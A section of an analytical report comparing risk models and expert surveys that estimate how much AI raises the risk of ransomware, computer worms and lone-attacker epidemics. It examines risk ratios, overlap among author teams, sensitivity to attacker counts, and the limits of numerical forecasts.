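Insurers would have to compare similar attacks with and without AI to find out how much AI costs them. Risk modellers make that comparison using estimates. Dividing the risk with AI by the risk without it gives a ratio that readers can compare across models, even when one model's results are in dollars and another's are in deaths. In the table, survey ratios use respondents' median answers, and the other ratios use the modellers' central estimates.

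| Model | Baseline | What counts as uplift | Safeguards and defenders | Unit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues, ransomware against smaller firms | Company, police and government data from before AI gave criminals much help | The hardest benchmark task that AI can solve | No effective safeguards; defences stay the same | Dollars per year | About 2.5 with the AI of October 2025; about 6 with AI that solves the hardest tasks |
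| Halstead and Righetti, worm survey | Respondents' estimates, assuming that AI stops improving | Imagined study: 25% of lone professionals can develop elite exploits | No safeguards; respondents could allow for better defences | Chance of a $10 billion worm; dollars per year | 3 to 3.5 for the chance; 3.3 to 4.5 for the damage |
| Righetti, epidemic started by a lone attacker | Past cases, other crimes, interviews and forecasts | Imagined trial: 10 more graduates in every 100 can make a virus | No safeguards; other obstacles stop the same share of people | Chance of an epidemic; deaths per year | 7 for both; his reviewers' medians imply 6 and 4 |
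| Williams and colleagues, epidemic forecasts | Respondents' overall forecast, including any help they expect from AI | A test result or an imagined ability | Whatever respondents expect; one scenario adds safeguards and screening | Chance of an epidemic | 5 for the virology test; 4 if half of non-experts can make influenza virus; 1.3 with safeguards and screening |
| Kim and Potluri, casualty score | None | None; the score rates AI's answers alone | Weakened safeguards; no defenders | Casualties per attempt | Cannot be calculated |

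The table omits Deloitte's fraud forecast because dividing its 2027 figure by its 2023 figure would measure growth in fraud from all causes.

The ransomware ratios are the roughest in the table. Murray and colleagues chart their own ratios, which divide one mean by another, but do not print the values. The figures of 2.5 and 6 come from multiplying their simulated experts' most likely values. Using the human experts' much higher estimates could put the ratio far above any other in the table.

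Most of these ratios also assume that attackers can get past an AI system's safeguards. If only some attackers can, and the rest do as well as they would have done without AI, the ratio becomes:

1 + share with access × (original ratio − 1)

With access for one attacker in five, a ratio of 7 falls to 2.2 and a ratio of 2.5 falls to 1.3.

### Why several ratios fall between three and seven

Estimates of AI's effect on computer worms and on epidemics are surprisingly close, given how little the two have in common. One reason is that the modellers choose how capable the imagined AI is. SaferAI kept only attacks in which it expected AI to help noticeably, and GovAI based both its models on an ability that would worry a developer. A weaker or stronger ability would have given a different estimate.

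Righetti's model shows how much this choice matters. With all else held fixed, the chance of an epidemic doubles if five more graduates in every hundred can make a virus, triples if ten more can, and rises elevenfold if fifty more can.

The two biological studies agree less than the table suggests. Williams and colleagues' respondents expected about four times the risk if half of non-experts could make influenza virus. In Righetti's model, raising graduates' success to the same level multiplies the risk by 11, even if nobody else benefits. Righetti's headline ratio of 7 is close to the respondents' 4 only because he assumed a much less helpful AI. Part of the difference arises because his model covers only lone attackers, while their forecast covers all human-caused epidemics, many of which would not depend on what beginners can do.

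Totals also hide large differences between groups of attackers. In Righetti's AI scenario, the risk from people with biology PhDs doubles, while the risk from science graduates rises 22-fold and that from everyone else 40-fold. The total rises only sevenfold because the PhDs account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk.

Probabilities also cannot exceed 100%, so someone who thinks worms are already likely cannot consistently say that AI would make them ten times more likely. In the second wave of the worm survey, the experts' median answers imply a baseline chance of a worm of about 38% a year, which AI could multiply by at most 2.6. The maximum is about 4 for the superforecasters' answers and 25 for Halstead and Righetti's own baseline of 4%.

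The ratio of risk with AI to baseline risk is meaningless for some attacks. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking the machinery of a uranium-processing plant. If nobody attempts this today, the baseline is zero, and any risk with AI is infinitely larger. The modellers mostly chose attacks with some precedent, which makes the estimates easier but leaves out harms that AI might make possible for the first time.

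The range of three to seven also depends on which results are included. Expected damage fell in two of SaferAI's nine scenarios, and the six experts who reviewed Righetti's epidemic model gave median death tolls only 1.4 times as high with AI as without it.

### Shared authors, forecasters and reviewers

The teams overlap a lot, so their similar ratios are weaker evidence that the ratios are about right than they would be if the teams were separate. Righetti wrote the epidemic model and co-wrote both the worm model and the forecasting study, the latter with Bridget Williams, its first author, and others. The Forecasting Research Institute published that study and helped run the surveys for both GovAI reports. Williams worked with GovAI on both reports.

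Some studies also used estimates from others. Righetti used experts' answers from the forecasting study to estimate how many people could already make a virus, so that study is one of his sources as well as a comparison for his results.

In the worm report, Halstead and Righetti moved their estimates roughly into line with their survey respondents' where the evidence about attackers' abilities was ambiguous. This was a reasonable use of the survey, but it means that the close match on those abilities is not independent confirmation. They mostly kept to their own reasoning about attackers' willingness, and their estimates there differ widely from the respondents'.

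SaferAI is a different organisation with a different method, but some of the same people worked on its cyberattack models or commented on them.

| Person | SaferAI cyberattack models | GovAI worm model | GovAI epidemic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luca Righetti | – | Author | Author |
| John Halstead | Adviser or reviewer | Author | Suggested edits |
| Matthew van der Merwe | Adviser or reviewer | Commented | Suggested edits |
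| Omer Nevo | Author | Commented | – |
| Asher Brass Gershovich | Author | Commented | – |

The modellers also borrowed from each other's frameworks. SaferAI and GovAI both sort hackers using the RAND scale, and Murray and colleagues started their list of attack types from one by Google DeepMind researchers.

None of this is improper. Few people know enough about both AI and either cyberattacks or biological weapons, and all three reports name the people who helped. SaferAI's report and the epidemic report add that helping does not imply endorsement. GovAI also had both of its reports peer reviewed. Still, Righetti also thanks one of the epidemic report's two peer reviewers for discussions and interviews, a sign of how small the field is.

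Overlap matters because people who share information tend to make the same mistakes. Halstead and Righetti argue that a group's median is usually more accurate than one person's estimate because individual errors cancel out. Errors cancel if some people guess too high and others too low, but all the respondents had read the same 16-page briefing, and a mistake in it could have pushed their estimates in the same direction.

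A standard formula gives a sense of the loss. If *n* people's errors have an average correlation of *r*, the average of their answers is only as reliable as the average of this many independent answers:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If the 21 opinions in the first wave of the worm survey had a correlation of 0.5, they would be equivalent to about two independent ones. Nobody has measured the real correlation, so this is only an illustration. But asking another twenty people of the same kind, with the same briefing, would hardly help. A new team with its own briefing and its own experts would probably add more information.

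### Ten times as many willing attackers

None of the modellers has a reliable count of the people who would carry out an attack. For ransomware, Murray and colleagues start with about 700 criminals and groups that rent ransomware from larger gangs. They assume that about 200 of these are groups of around ten people, that 40% of those attack firms of the right size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in by exploiting a software flaw. This leaves about ten groups.

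Some of these estimates are very uncertain. The proportion of ransomware attacks involving data theft ranges from 30% to 96% across the sources that Murray and colleagues list, partly because those sources count different things. The 90% range for the number of groups is 1 to 40.

The number of people who would try to start an epidemic is even harder to estimate, and the rates in Righetti's model and his appendix differ by a factor of 30. A tenfold error is therefore possible in either model. The table shows how such an error would change the central estimates.

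| Assumption | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware, original estimate | $102 million a year | About $260 million a year | 2.5 |
| Ten times as many criminal groups | $1.02 billion a year | About $2.6 billion a year | 2.5 |
| Epidemic, original estimate | 0.15% a year | 1.1% a year | 7 |
| Ten times as many people try | 1.5% a year | 11% a year | 7 |
| Ten times as many biology PhDs try | 1.2% a year | 3.2% a year | 2.7 |
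| Ten times as many people without a biology PhD try | 0.48% a year | 9.2% a year | 19 |

If the estimated number of attackers is wrong by the same factor with and without AI, the ratio of the two risks is unaffected, but the estimate of the harm that AI adds is wrong. With ten times as many attackers, the added harm from ransomware rises from about $160 million to $1.6 billion a year, and the added chance of an epidemic rises from one percentage point a year to almost ten.

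An error in the other direction could change a decision. Righetti puts the added harm at about $100 billion a year, which GovAI treats as OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. If only a tenth as many people tried, the added harm would be $10 billion, but the ratio would still be 7. To tell whether an AI system crosses a threshold in dollars or deaths, a developer therefore needs the absolute estimate, which is less reliable than the ratio.

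The last two rows show that even the ratio is reliable only if the error is the same for every type of attacker. AI helps biology PhDs relatively little, so the model exaggerates AI's relative effect if it counts too few willing PhDs and understates it if it counts too few willing beginners. The ratio would also change if AI attracted more attackers. For example, if there were ten times as many ransomware groups in the AI scenario only, the ransomware ratio would rise from 2.5 to about 25.

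Records of ransom payments limit how far off an estimate of the number of ransomware groups can be. In SaferAI's baseline, each group collects about $2.1 million a year, so a hundred groups would collect about $210 million. That is about a quarter of the $813 million that Chainalysis recorded worldwide in 2024, which is high but possible. A thousand groups would collect more than the recorded total. There is no comparable total for checking estimates of how many people are planning epidemics.

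The same tenfold error would barely change the estimate in GovAI's worm model. Halstead and Righetti put the chance that at least one lone professional is willing at 85%. Ten times as many willing hackers could raise it only to 100%, increasing the estimated risk from lone professionals by less than a fifth. The estimate looks stable only because the model has no separate parameter for the number of attackers.

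### Are the numbers too precise?

A common objection to all these models is that a number looks more certain than the evidence behind it. Halstead and Righetti, citing research by Friedman and colleagues (2018), acknowledge that people may give numerical estimates too much weight. They reply, much as Righetti does about terrorism, that the main alternative is intuition, which is also prone to bias.

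They also attach a verbal confidence rating to many of their estimates, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. They have high confidence that some lone hacker would release a worm if able, but low confidence in their estimates for criminal groups and states. These ratings are useful, but they are lost when someone quotes only the headline figure of $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

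Murray and colleagues answer that nuclear power and aviation also took decades to develop their methods, and that publishing rough numbers lets experts point to the ones they dispute. The comparison with those industries is more encouraging about the method than about the data. Engineers can test a valve thousands of times to find out how often it fails. Laboratory trials can similarly estimate a beginner's chance of making a virus, but they can't measure how many people want to cause an epidemic.

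The modellers differ in how much they think their own numbers can support. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures and suggest using them for relative comparisons, such as deciding which risks to deal with first. Halstead and Righetti think their results justify testing whether AI can develop elite exploits and, if it can, considering safeguards. Righetti goes furthest, writing that AI that passes his two thresholds would probably require some targeted safeguards.

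This order is understandable even though the epidemic model has the least data behind it, because a developer does not need a precise estimate to take precautions against millions of deaths. Relative comparisons are not always more reliable, either. In the tenfold example, a mistake about which attackers are willing can move the ratio from 7 to 2.7 or 19.

### Earlier forecasts and later evidence

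A forecast of "an attack" is hard to score unless it also specifies the attack's size. Righetti mentions a 2005 survey by US senator Richard Lugar, in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Insurgents in Iraq used chlorine bombs in 2007, so the forecast was arguably right, though few readers would have pictured such an attack.

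Newer surveys specify a size, such as $10 billion in damage or 100,000 deaths. But many of their questions assume that AI has gained a particular ability, and nobody can score the answers if AI never gains it in the way described. Halstead and Righetti point out that respondents therefore had no reward for accuracy on those questions and will get no feedback. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that events later settled, so their record is weaker evidence of skill on these.

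Similar models can give different answers when people disagree about what numbers to put into them. Righetti notes that Ron Fouchier and Lynn Klotz reached very different conclusions about the risk of laboratory accidents, much as Bunn and Mueller did about nuclear terrorism.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, the 2024 review by Peppin and colleagues, assessed the evidence before most of these risk models existed. It found that AI posed no immediate biological risk, but that finding applied to the systems of that time and is now out of date. By 2025 OpenAI was warning that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping beginners create known biological threats, and AI had matched a leading team of virologists on a written test.

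Peppin and colleagues' demand for better evidence has held up well. They found numerical accounts of how AI could lead to an epidemic lacking, and researchers have since published some. Researchers have also run a laboratory trial with beginners, which found no clear benefit from AI.

On cyber risk, Halstead and Righetti cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as evidence that AI's abilities are improving very quickly. This supports the premise of the cyber models but is relevant to only some of their risk factors. Better hacking ability makes an attack more likely to succeed, but estimating the number of willing attackers and the damage they would do requires separate evidence.

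### A government exercise for insurers

Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, argues that the US federal government should require insurers to price the most severe AI risks, as it has for years required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks.

Such an exercise could reduce the overlap among modellers. Insurers have their own staff and claims records, and have to pay if they underestimate a loss. If the government gave them all the same scenario, such as a worm that encrypts data on 30 million computers, the spread of their answers would show how uncertain the damage is.

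However, insurers know most about the losses they cover. A worm would also harm people and businesses without insurance, and most of the harm from an epidemic would be deaths. The exercise's totals would be too low without a separate estimate of uninsured harm.

Estimating the damage from an attack also does not show how likely the attack is. If twenty insurers agreed that a worm would cost $50 billion, the expected annual loss would be $500 million if the chance of release each year were 1%, and $5 billion if it were 10%. Insurers have little special knowledge of how many people would release one. Intelligence agencies and police may know more, because they have records of plots that never became public. A government running the exercise could ask them to estimate the number of attackers and ask insurers to estimate the damage.
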